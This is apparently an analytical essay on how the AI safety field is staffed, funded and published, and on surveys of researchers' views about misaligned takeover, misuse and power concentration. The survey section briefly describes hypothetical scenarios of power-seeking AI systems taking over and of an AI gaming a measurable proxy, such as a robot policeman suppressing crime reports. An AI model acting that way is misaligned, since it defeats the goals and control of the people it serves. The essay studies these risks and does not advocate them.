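"Research" in this argument includes research on governance. A lawyer who writes papers about liability for AI accidents counts as a researcher, so a field could have too many researchers without having too many computer scientists. The April 2026 review found 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships and gave a rough estimate of several hundred people completing them each year. It projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships in 2026, about twice the total number of jobs McAleese counted.

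A reader who had done a lot of hiring gave the best defence of the present system. He would hire a researcher who had become a manager over a manager with a business degree, because he could teach a technical person to manage people but couldn't teach a manager enough about the technology to set priorities. A mathematician who had worked in the civil service agreed. He had given mathematics lessons to a group of non-technical staff at an effective altruist organisation, and they had dropped out. The poster said the first reply had changed his mind.

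Job advertisements give some support to the author's original view. Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, analysed three years of AI safety and security vacancies on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Of 349 leadership posts, 52% were tagged for management skills, 34% for policy and only 9% for research. The tags record only the main skills for a job, so employers may still have expected these leaders to know the technology well. Across all the vacancies, 43% were tagged for research and 24% for policy, and nearly half of the policy jobs were also tagged for research.

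Employers also say they struggle to find policy people. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reported that the hardest people to find included good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. The employers thought one to three years of general policy experience was plenty, which makes the shortage more puzzling, since many people in Washington and Brussels have that much. The difficulty of moving into the field may help explain it. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, thirteen people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as policy, law and operations said that getting into AI safety was the most complicated career move they had ever made.

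The mismatch dates back to at least 2019. Rethink Charity (2019) asked effective altruists about areas in which they had at least three years of work or graduate study. Of the 1,206 who answered, 27% named software engineering, 17% mathematics and statistics, and 10% government and policy. In a different survey that year, the movement's leaders put government and policy first among the things it needed more of, just ahead of management. Yet people applying for jobs at effective altruist organisations were more likely to have government experience than people who already worked there. At least some people with policy experience were therefore applying, though the survey covered effective altruism in general and doesn't show why they hadn't been hired.

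### Where the security people are

McAleese's technical list includes five organisations under AI security, which together have 21 people, or about 3% of the technical total. The field appears to neglect information security, and a lack of skill would not easily explain this.

Job advertisements suggest that most security specialists work outside the teams McAleese counted. Information security was among the main skills for 19% of the vacancies Zurek studied, including 49% of those at AI companies and 12% of those elsewhere. AI companies need to protect their models from theft whether or not they worry about existential risk. The people who do this probably work in security departments, which McAleese had no reason to count as AI safety teams. A security engineer at Anthropic may do more to prevent a stolen model from causing a catastrophe than many of the people McAleese counted.

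It is less clear whether there is a shortage of security specialists. Companies advertise many security jobs, and the April 2026 review found very few programmes that train people for them. It also cited a 2023 survey in which respondents often said the field needed information security experts. But the advertisements don't show that companies struggle to fill these jobs, and Barnes did not report security among the hard-to-find profiles. The board also deliberately includes security jobs, so we can't use its vacancies to estimate security's share of AI safety work as a whole.

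There are even fewer figures on training in national and international security. McAleese sorted non-technical organisations by activity, such as research, governance or advocacy, rather than by subject. His list includes the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, with 20 people, but it doesn't show how many people in the field have training in arms control, intelligence or war.

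### Mathematicians looking for work

New arrivals may make the field more mathematical. In 2026, a mathematician wrote on LessWrong that colleagues were in despair because amateurs could now get AI systems to prove important theorems. He said senior people were leaving for AI companies, and he thought they hadn't spent even five minutes thinking about extinction. He had told people he knew about the danger, and thought he had persuaded about 20 of them that the chance of catastrophe was above 5%. He mainly hoped to stop mathematicians from making AI more powerful, and considered recruiting them into alignment a bonus.

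Others are trying to recruit mathematicians directly. One mathematician replied that he had just released more than 100 pages of open problems in AI safety for mathematicians, written with the help of AI. He was looking for problems to fit the skills mathematicians already have. That could still be worthwhile if the problems are important, but readers disagreed about whether they are. One thought many of the problems in this area were too vague or too hard to make progress on. A former alignment researcher thought the central difficulty was philosophical, so mathematicians would be drawn to the wrong parts of it.

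If many mathematicians move into AI safety, they could help show whether working in the field changes people's views, which headcounts can't show. Those who move because AI has taken over their old jobs may not have been worried about AI risk beforehand, so they would be good people to survey on arrival and again a few years later.

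## Where the money and the papers went

The claim that funders caused AI safety's lean toward technical work is true only if they gave more money to that work and did so because they preferred it. Grant lists can show whether they gave more, but testing whether they preferred it also requires knowing who applied.

### The 2015 grants

In January 2015, Elon Musk promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a Boston charity, for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute called for proposals, and about 300 researchers asked for a total of $105 million. According to its *2015 Annual Report* (2016), the institute awarded $7.1 million to 37 teams, about 7% of what researchers had asked for.

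The report gives an amount for each grant. These add up to $6.7 million, a little less than the announced total. The institute didn't label the grants as technical or non-technical, but most are easy to sort from their titles and from the project summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*:

| Kind of work | Grants | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
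| Technical research | 25 | $4.03 million | 60% |
| Policy, strategy, ethics and economics | 8 | $2.22 million | 33% |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.45 million | 7% |

The largest technical grant, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell at Berkeley for work on AI systems that learn what people want by watching them. The second group includes projects on legal liability for the actions of autonomous machines, human control of weapons, and tax policy in an automated economy.

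A few grants could go in either group. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist, got $200,000 to simulate how trading algorithms might destabilise financial markets, and planned to use the results to design market rules and regulation. Moving his grant and two other borderline ones out of the technical group would cut that group's share of the money to 54%. Either way, technical work got more than half, but policy and related subjects got at least a third.

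That is close to what the institute had planned. In its call for proposals, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, the Future of Life Institute expected to spend very roughly 50% on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education. It said it would adjust these shares to the number and quality of the applications. Technical work ended up with about ten percentage points more than planned, almost all of it from education's share. Policy, law, ethics and economics together got 33% instead of 35%.

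Most of the policy money, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, for a research centre on AI strategy. The Future of Life Institute had invited proposals for centres only on AI policy, including forecasting, so computer scientists could not compete for this money by proposing a technical centre. Applicants for the 32 ordinary research grants could propose work in any of the fields, and policy and related subjects got only seven of these grants, worth 15% of the money. The donor's clearest intervention in 2015 therefore made the field less technical than it would otherwise have been.

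It did not necessarily make the field less worried about takeover by misaligned AI, the main subject of *Superintelligence*. A policy grant may fund research on how governments could prevent an AI takeover, and a technical grant may fund defences against misuse. Grant lists therefore show which methods were funded more reliably than which dangers the work addressed.

### What Open Philanthropy preferred

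Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, contributed $1,186,000 to the 2015 grants because it thought that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy explained that nobody could yet know which research would matter, so it hoped to support "experts from a variety of backgrounds". With low confidence, it favoured some research areas, which were all technical apart from general forecasting, such as making systems more transparent and more robust in unfamiliar situations.

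Open Philanthropy also took part in choosing the winners. One of its advisers, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, sat on the review panel. He argued for letting 11 proposals through to the second round, and ten got through. Open Philanthropy wrote in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) that those ten would probably have failed in the first round without him. Four of them won grants, so he probably made the difference for four of the 37 grants. Open Philanthropy did not name the four projects, so we can't tell whether he made the list of winners more technical.

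The same review contains the best direct evidence that a major donor preferred technical work. Looking back after a year and a half, Open Philanthropy thought four of the 37 projects were especially likely to help the field grow, and nine others were promising enough that it might have funded them itself. It counted six of the 37 as policy and strategy projects, and it probably would not have wanted to fund any of those directly.

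This is suggestive, but Open Philanthropy had looked at the six projects only briefly and had little confidence in its judgement. It also thought that some of them would have gone ahead without the grants, which is a reason not to fund even a good project. And a funder can reject six particular policy projects without rejecting policy work in general.

Open Philanthropy meant to influence the field. It recommended a gift of $100,000 for a Stanford group studying the security of machine learning, including how learned models behave in the worst case. One of its reasons was that more money for such areas would "move the field in a direction we consider positive". The gift was small and went to a student who was already doing the work, so it could help shift the field without changing anyone's mind about what to study.

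### The policy grants

If Open Philanthropy simply preferred technical work, its largest grants should be technical. The table compares three of its well-known early technical grants with its largest policy grant of the period.

| Year | Recipient | Amount | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.6 million | Technical |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million | Mostly technical |
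| 2017 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $3.75 million | Technical |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | $55 million | Policy and security |

The 2019 grant was larger than the other three combined. It paid for a new centre in Washington to study what AI and other new technologies mean for national security, and to advise policymakers. Even the OpenAI grant was partly about governance, because it gave Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, a seat on OpenAI's board.

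The Georgetown grant is hard to reconcile with the idea that donors cared only about problems that mathematicians could work on. Open Philanthropy paid for a centre under Jason Matheny, who had previously run a research agency for the US intelligence services. It did not try to turn alignment researchers into security experts, which evidence from medical research suggests would have been expensive. People with the right skills were available, and a donor with enough money could hire them.

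A critic could reply that the grant came four years after the first large round, by which time the field's habits had formed. The size of a grant may also matter less than the number of grants. If a donor makes thirty technical grants of $1 million and one policy grant of $55 million, it spends more on policy. But a student looking through the list of grants for people like herself will find thirty technical projects and one policy centre, and may reasonably conclude that technical work is the safer career.

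Policy money and technical money are also hard to separate because the Georgetown centre, which began with a policy grant, was helping to pay for technical work. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the centre and Coefficient Giving among the principal supporters of FAR.AI, which does technical research and secured more than $30 million of commitments in 2025.

### Recent grants

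Open Philanthropy made about $28 million in recorded technical safety grants in 2024, according to an analysis cited by the Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk. Of this, 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave. This is technical work, but much of it isn't alignment research in the strict sense. For example, a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon is about misuse, and its results may be more useful to a regulator than to an engineer.

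Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical proposals offered roughly $40 million across 21 research areas, as the Longterm Wiki also records, with more available if the applications were good enough. A separate call for governance work, *Request for Proposals*, had a deadline in January 2026. It invites work on policy, law, international coordination and technical governance, with typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. It gives no overall budget, so the two calls don't show how the donor divides its money between technical and governance work.

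Total funding is now far larger than either call. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of donors, estimates from public records that Coefficient Giving made 226 AI safety grants in 2025, worth about $400 million, and projects that it will give $1 billion in 2026. These figures are rough, and the digest doesn't separate technical from governance work. The $40 million technical call would be a tenth of the 2025 total, but that can't be taken as the technical share because Coefficient Giving also makes technical grants outside its calls.

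Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly 70% of the 2025 money in the digest, so its preferences could affect the whole field. But not all of the next largest donors lean towards technical work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave about $35 million in 2025, gets its money from Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. His priorities include liability laws, certification of data centres, speed limits on AI development, and committees that can veto it. He also likes technical measures such as controls built into hardware. Macroscopic gave about $30 million and concentrates on misuse, the welfare of AI systems, and cooperation between them.

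Tallinn's list is a counterexample to the law of the instrument, which would predict that someone who made his fortune in software would look for a solution there. He may be unusual, but donors can pay for work they couldn't do themselves.

### Whether the money led or followed

Takeover by misaligned AI was already the field's main worry before the large donors arrived. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces the history. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became MIRI, and in 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Their early work was mainly about how hard it would be to give a very intelligent machine the right goals, and what would happen if people failed. In 2014, neither group had a budget above about $1 million. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that year, and Burden suggests that the publicity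 around it may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed.

On this account, worry about AI persuaded large donors to give, so their donations cannot have caused that worry. They could, however, have spread it by paying more people to work on the problem, and they could have changed how people approached it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were not machine learning researchers, and much of the field's later expansion was in machine learning. But Burden attributes some of this expansion to the success of neural networks after 2012, which attracted talent and gave safety researchers something to experiment on. Funding and research opportunities grew at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

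Political and social scientists joined the field later, as AI governance developed, partly to find political solutions to misalignment and partly because more people had realised that some dangers don't come from technical errors.

We cannot tell from the published list of grants whether donors favoured technical applicants without knowing who applied. Excluding conferences and education projects, the Future of Life Institute made 25 technical grants and eight for policy and related subjects. Suppose there were 300 applications, 280 technical and 20 for policy. Then 9% of the technical applicants succeeded, compared with 40% of the policy applicants, and the selection strongly favoured policy. If there had been 150 of each, the same grants would mean that 17% of the technical applicants succeeded, compared with 5% of the policy applicants.

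GiveWell said it could not share the rejected proposals, so we don't know which case is closer to the truth. Applications to the MATS training programme were already mostly technical before selection, but students applying to a programme known for alignment research may not resemble professors applying for grants.

Even a full list of applicants would miss people who were put off by the terms of the grants. Those terms can influence a field's topics even if the donor has no preference among them. Reviewers in 2015 wanted small projects, and the institute told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants told GiveWell that they were considering withdrawing because the proposals were so long and the grants so small. Some strong proposals from leading universities did drop out between rounds, and GiveWell thought this might explain why deep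 learning, then the most exciting part of AI, was somewhat underrepresented among the winners.

The grants were also too small to have changed what many established scientists studied. Open Philanthropy found that a typical three-year project cost about $60,000 a year, less than it would have expected to pay for one graduate student. Getting a medical scientist to change topic even slightly took around $1 million a year extra. We would therefore expect most of the winners to have already been working on something similar, and there is some sign that they were. By 2017, Open Philanthropy had become more worried about researchers proposing to continue work they would have done anyway and just calling it safety research to suit the donor.

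Small grants can have larger effects if other funders copy them. Open Philanthropy reported that Stuart Russell had argued for including similar language in a call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation. It also thought that a US military research programme on explainable AI might be connected to the 2015 grants, but had no specific evidence of this. Government agencies have much more money than the institute did, so a private donor's early choice of topics could matter more by influencing what agencies fund than through the donor's own grants.

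Treating donors and researchers as two separate groups, one of which influences the other, can also be misleading. GiveWell disclosed that two of its analysts shared a house with MIRI's director, and that MIRI's former director had become a GiveWell analyst. Five applicants had links to the Future of Humanity Institute, where another analyst involved in the decision had worked. People who live and work together may come to prefer the same projects before anyone applies for a grant. If an alignment researcher and her donor both learned to fear AI takeover from the same friends, her grant doesn't show that either influenced the other.

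Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research, so it is more responsible for its current mix of grants than a donor that waits for applications. If its grants were mostly technical, the applicant pool alone would not explain why. Its preferences would also be harder to infer from rejected applications now, because it may never have approached the people it didn't want to fund.

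A better test today would use the dates of the donor's calls for proposals. When the donor names 21 areas for technical research, one could compare grant winners' papers before and after the call with those of applicants who narrowly missed out. This would help show whether the winners moved into those areas or already worked there. If only the winners moved, the money probably caused it. If both groups moved, the call may have changed what everyone works on, or both groups may have been following the same advances in AI. If neither group moved, the donor was paying for work that people already wanted to do.

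### What the papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, classified 1,780 papers on AI safety and 1,770 on AI ethics. The ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they started with 383 safety papers from an earlier review and added 1,397, mostly from the websites of 35 organisations and research groups. One author read every title and abstract, in random order, and gave each paper up to three labels for the risks it addressed and up to three for the remedies.

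The most common risks in the safety papers were mistakes in how people design and test a system, such as choosing a poor model, fitting it too closely to its training data, or relying on a bad benchmark. Many papers were about systems that fail when conditions change, or that do something unsafe while learning by trial and error. Goals that differ from what the designers intended were a prominent topic among several, but most of the papers were about something else. We would expect the opposite if alignment researchers' fear of takeover dominated the field's output.

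The most common remedies were ways to make systems more robust, for example against deliberate attacks or unfamiliar data. Monitoring and testing were also common, as was interpretability. None of the eight broad groups of remedies in the safety papers is mainly about law or politics, although the safe deployment group includes some governance. The ethics papers had a separate group for governance, accountability and compliance, which was one of the largest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that safety researchers almost never use participatory methods, in which the people affected by a system help design or assess it.

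These results are better evidence that published safety research is overwhelmingly technical than that it is overwhelmingly about takeover. A researcher who makes image classifiers more robust may have no opinion about takeover, yet her paper counts as AI safety here. The classification also makes political dangers hard to find, because power concentration has no main heading and AI-assisted coups are grouped with robots and biological weapons under risks in particular domains. Only one person labelled the papers, so there is no way to tell how often a second reader would have disagreed.

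AI companies' own research leans technical even without philanthropists' money. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI by five leading AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, with declining attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias. The paper also found little research on several risky uses, including medicine and finance.

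Companies have a commercial reason to study alignment, since customers want a product that does what they ask. They have less reason to publish research showing that their product misleads patients, and still less to investigate whether they are becoming too powerful. These incentives would produce a technical literature even if the companies employed as many lawyers and sociologists as engineers, and could do so even if the engineers privately thought that power concentration was the greater danger.

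Safety researchers also seldom write papers with people who study AI's social harms. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations were within either the safety or the ethics community, and about 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. If people chose co-authors at random, about half of collaborations would be within one community when the two were the same size, and 68% when one was four times as large as the other. The separation is therefore real, but the 80% figure overstates it if the communities differ much in size.

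This separation matters for the belief claim because people may adopt their colleagues' views. A safety researcher who writes only with other safety researchers will seldom have to defend her priorities to a co-author who doubts them. But co-authors usually share a method, and researchers who have never written a paper together may still argue with each other in person. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the language of safety papers has been getting closer to that of ethics papers. This could mean that the fields are converging, or that researchers in both now use the same AI systems to help them write.

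### Work that leaves no paper

Counting papers exaggerates how much of the field's work is technical, because technical researchers publish more of what they do. An interpretability researcher needs papers to get her next job. Someone who persuades a legislator to amend a bill may leave no public record, and a security engineer who stops a foreign government from stealing a model has good reasons to keep her methods secret.

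Differences in publication rates can make technical work a much larger share of papers than of jobs. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that 600 people worked in technical AI safety jobs and 500 in non-technical ones. If each technical person published two papers a year and each non-technical person published one every two years, they would write 1,200 and 250 papers a year, respectively. Technical work would then make up 83% of the papers, although technical people hold only 55% of the jobs.

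A study's choice of organisations can widen the gap between funding and paper counts. The 35 sources that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used include policy organisations such as RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI, but not the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which received $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Its reports therefore added nothing to the count through those sources.

Leaving out blog posts has a less predictable effect. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded blog posts because such posts usually lack the information needed for this kind of analysis. But alignment researchers publish a lot of their theoretical work on LessWrong and similar sites, and people who write about AI policy also use blogs and newsletters. The count therefore probably understates both the most speculative alignment research and the most practical political work, and overstates the share of ordinary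 machine learning that lies between them.

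## Do technical and governance researchers inside the field see different risks?

The most direct test of the belief claim is whether alignment researchers attribute more of the total risk to misaligned takeover than governance researchers do. Several surveys have collected answers from both groups, but nobody has published a full comparison. The closest is a blogger's description of graphs in an unpublished paper.

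### The 2020 survey

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, is now mainly of historical interest because the answers date from August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out. The survey went to 135 researchers at leading safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. It asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and then to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have caused it. This question tests the belief claim well because it asks directly how researchers divide the risk among scenarios.

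Three of the five named scenarios involve AI systems with the wrong goals. In one, a single hostile system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. In another, training accidentally produces many systems that seek influence, and humans lose all control once those systems are capable enough. In the third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about. In his blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Scott Alexander gives the example of a robot policeman that reduces the crime rate by making crimes harder to report. The other two are deliberate misuse of AI and a war made worse by AI. Respondents could also assign probability to "other scenarios".

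The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other". The median respondent put a total of 50% on the three misalignment scenarios. Respondents disagreed widely, and every scenario was given 70% or more by at least one of them. So even in 2020, the field did not agree that misaligned AI would be the cause of a catastrophe.

The questionnaire's design may partly explain the 50%. Three of the six options were about misalignment, so someone with no opinion who split the probability evenly would also have given misalignment 50%. Few respondents seem to have split it evenly, since 64% of them gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. But people who have to divide a total among listed options tend to give more equal shares. A list with one kind of misalignment and three kinds of dictatorship might have produced a much lower figure. Clarke and colleagues also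 acknowledged that their scenarios were not cleanly separate. These problems matter less for comparing technical and governance researchers, because they all saw the same list.

The published summary doesn't include that comparison, but Alexander, who had seen the full paper, reported a slight tendency for people to worry more about scenarios related to their own field. People in government and policy worried more about war and misuse, while people in technology worried more about failing to solve hard optimisation problems. He found the graphs hard to read, but thought the difference was something like 10% versus 15%.

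The belief claim predicts this difference, which is the only direct evidence for the claim from inside the field. One group rated a scenario about one and a half times as likely as the other did, but the gap is small in absolute terms. The median respondent put the overall chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10%, so a gap of five percentage points in a scenario's share of that risk is only half a percentage point of overall risk. That would not give anyone much reason to change careers.

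The gap could also be due to chance. The published spread of answers suggests a standard deviation of very roughly 15 percentage points for a typical scenario. If about half the respondents were technical, the difference between the two groups' averages would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. Chance alone would then produce a gap of at least five points in either direction about 15% of the time. The policy group was higher on both war and misuse, which slightly strengthens the case for a real difference. But each person's answers had to add up to 100%, so the gaps on different scenarios are not independent.

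Clarke and colleagues also asked how respondents' views had changed since their first year in the field, and 69% had lowered their estimate for the scenario in which a single system takes over. If the job had simply made people more afraid of what they worked on, we would expect most technical researchers to have raised their estimates. The fall is easier to explain if people joined with estimates that were too high and then learned more. However, they may have shifted probability to another kind of misalignment, or come to think that some other catastrophe would happen first. They were also recalling their old opinions, which people often do badly.

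The survey's respondents may have overrated their own community's usefulness. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 10% to 25% when the survey asked them to suppose that effective altruists, rationalists and people with similar concerns for the long-term future did no more work on AI safety or governance. Comparing medians is crude, but the increase suggests that respondents expected their community's further work to remove more than half of the risk.

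### Fifteen technical researchers and four strategists

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and got 44 replies. He first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. He then asked the same about AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Respondents could say whether they had done a lot of technical research, a lot of governance or strategy research, or both.

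Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give an answer above 10% to the first question. Of the 19 respondents who named one of those organisations and did technical or strategy research, 11 gave an answer above 10%. These were 10 of the 15 technical researchers (67%) and one of the four people who did strategy but not technical work (25%), which looks like a large difference between the groups.

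Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, shows how seriously to take it. Suppose a researcher's role makes no difference. Then the four strategists are in effect a random four of the 19 people, 11 of whom gave high answers. There are 3,876 ways to choose four people from 19. To get exactly one high answer, we choose one of the 11 people who gave high answers and three of the eight who didn't, which can happen in 11 × 56 = 616 ways. The other possibilities work out in the same way:

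| High answers among the four strategists | Ways to choose them | Probability if role makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 1.8% |
| 1 (the actual result) | 616 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 1,540 | 39.7% |
| 3 | 1,320 | 34.1% |
| 4 | 330 | 8.5% |

The test adds up the probabilities of every outcome no more likely than the actual one. Those outcomes are zero, one and four high answers among the strategists, and their probabilities total 26%. A result at least this unusual would therefore occur about a quarter of the time even if technical researchers and strategists had identical views. The test doesn't show that their views were identical, because with only four strategists, the result would have been significant at the usual 5% level only if none of them had given a high answer. Bensinger would have needed more than 20 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true difference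 between 67% and 25%.

The result also depends heavily on the 10% cutoff. Two strategists at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave answers very close to 10%. If their answers had differed by a percentage point or two, the strategists' share could have been as high as 75%, above the technical researchers' share.

A researcher's employer may matter more than their role. Five respondents said they worked at MIRI, and their average answer to the second question was 80%, compared with about 28% among people who named another organisation. If all five were technical researchers who also gave high answers to the first question, which seems likely but isn't certain, then excluding them would leave five of 10 technical researchers with high answers, compared with one of four strategists. The test's p-value would then be 58% instead of 26%. MIRI's staff may have had unusual views because of whom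 MIRI hired or what they learned there, but other technical researchers had similar training and were much less worried.

Bensinger didn't ask about misuse or power concentration, so the answers can't show how people divided the risk among its causes. A strategist who gave 10% might have thought a dictatorship was twice as likely as misalignment, or half as likely.

The median answers were 20% for too little technical research and 30% for AI systems not doing what people intended. If respondents had thought that technical research was enough to prevent misalignment, their answers to both questions should have been about the same. Some explained that developers might ignore the research or apply it badly. One person, who answered 20% and 90%, described technical research as necessary but far from sufficient. These responses support alignment researcher Steven Byrnes's claim that his colleagues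 didn't generally think solving alignment would be enough, although the published comments don't show which of these respondents were technical researchers.

The two surveys also show how much the wording of a question can matter. Clarke and colleagues asked about every kind of existential catastrophe from AI, including misuse, and got a median of 10%. Nine months later, Bensinger surveyed an overlapping set of organisations and asked only about AI systems not doing what people intended. He got 30%, although this risk is only part of the one in the earlier survey and so can't be larger. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in the earlier survey worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in the later one. That explains some of the difference, but answers from people who named other employers were still high.

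The format may explain some of the rest. Clarke and colleagues had respondents choose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have suggested that low answers were normal. Bensinger let people write any number. He also asked about a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, which may have sounded more likely than an existential catastrophe. If such differences in format and wording can triple an estimate, we can't learn much by comparing alignment researchers' answers to one question with governance researchers' answers to another.

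A later survey came closer to providing the missing figures for governance. In late 2022, 107 people knowledgeable about AI governance answered Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which asked them to rate 53 possible goals for governance work and included a question about the risk of existential catastrophe from AI. Rethink Priorities shares a summary on request and expects recipients to follow its policy on sharing the contents, so there is no public figure to compare with the alignment researchers' answers.

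### What the field's leaders want more of

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, surveyed attendees and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. The organisers also asked whether people trying to reduce existential risks should direct more or fewer resources to various dangers, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

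AI-enabled human takeover, an extreme form of power concentration such as a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for work on it. Misaligned takeover scored −0.14. Respondents also chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. The most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14.

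These results count against a simple version of the streetlight story, in which people in AI safety see only the problems that suit mathematicians. If that were true, the field's leaders would presumably ask for more mathematicians. Instead, most of them wanted more work on a political danger, and they preferred nearly every kind of institutional work on the list to more technical research.

But the survey's published results don't separate answers by role or training, and leaders may not resemble the people they lead. Running an organisation involves raising money, recruiting staff and talking to officials. By the law of the instrument, people who spend their days on this work would overrate advocacy, just as a mathematician would overrate theorems.

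The answers are also weak evidence of how likely respondents think each risk is, because they concern how to change the current allocation of effort. Suppose a leader puts the chance of misaligned takeover at 15% and of human takeover at 5%, and thinks the field spends 90% of its money on the first and 10% on the second. If she wanted spending to be proportional to probability, she would prefer a split of 75% to 25%. She would therefore answer "less" for misaligned takeover and "more" for human takeover, even though she thinks misaligned takeover is three times as likely. Some respondents did take neglect into account. One wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it, and another had mostly considered which problems were most neglected.

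The average of −0.14 for misaligned takeover is weak evidence that leaders as a whole wanted to cut this work. If the answers had a standard deviation of about one point, that average would be only about one standard error below zero. The +0.78 for human takeover would be about six standard errors above zero, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

Respondents who saw an even chance of AI that could do more than 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards more resources for work on misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. This may be because people who expect such AI soon think there is little time left to solve alignment. If so, a mathematician and a lawyer who agreed about timing might also agree about resources. To test this, the organisers would have to compare people in different roles who had similar expectations about timing.

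One reader of the results objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared a particular outlook, and that prominent people had promoted human takeover as a priority concern in memos circulated before the event. He argued that polling the guests afterwards and announcing that leaders agreed would create an echo chamber. He guessed that the outlook represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another critic listed groups that might be missing, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause, and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee thought that about half of the groups on that critic's list were decently represented.

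An organiser accepted part of this but thought the effect was smaller than the reader suggested. The organisers had recommended some memos at first, but soon began ranking them by attendees' votes. Memos calling for more emphasis on risks from aligned AI, such as power concentration, got many votes, while some of the recommended memos got fewer. The organiser also thought many people had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, but didn't have complete data.

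The votes don't settle the argument, since people could have voted for a memo because it persuaded them or because they already agreed with it. Comparing answers given before and after the memos appeared would help, if the organisers still have the dates. The choice of guests may matter more. An average of −0.14 across 59 people is a total of about −8 points, so nine more guests who each answered "more" for misaligned takeover would have made the average positive, and MIRI alone could have supplied them.

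The same reader pointed out that the question was ambiguous. Some people may have wanted more resources for everything, while others assumed a fixed budget and had to score something lower. If technical researchers tended to read the question one way and governance researchers the other, their scores would differ even if they agreed about the danger and the budget.

### Effective altruists and what they studied

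Surveys of effective altruists are much larger, and researchers could use them to compare people by what they studied. In *EA Survey 2017 Series* (2017), computer science made up 18.9% of the subjects respondents named, mathematics 16.1% and philosophy 9.9%. If training drove concern about AI, people who studied computer science should have given AI higher priority than people who studied philosophy.

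Dullaghan (2020), in *EA Survey 2019 Series*, could have tested this but left subject of study out of the main statistical models for fear that any choice of subjects would look like cherry-picking. The omission is defensible because ten or so subjects and about a dozen causes allow over a hundred comparisons, and we would expect several to look significant by chance.

An exploratory analysis of 1,307 respondents included subject of study when looking for characteristics and priorities that went together. Activity in the effective altruism community dominated the results, and the most active people were more likely to give AI top priority. The first two dimensions of the analysis captured only about 14% of the variation, so training could still matter a lot, but the results give no sign that it mattered most.

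Membership of LessWrong was a better predictor. With the other factors in the model held constant, members' odds of giving AI top priority were 2.5 times those of non-members (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.4). This fits the idea that people adopt the views of the community they join. But LessWrong members were also more technical than average: 14% had at least three years' work or graduate study in machine learning, compared with 9% of all respondents. Dullaghan left subject of study out of the model, so some of the apparent effect of membership may be due to members' training.

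Gender complicates the comparison in a similar way. In the 2018 survey, 22.6% of men and 9.3% of women made AI their top priority. In 2019, 33% of men had experience in software engineering, compared with 10% of women. A simple comparison of programmers with everyone else would therefore partly be a comparison of men with women, much as it was for the scientists who judged nuclear risk.

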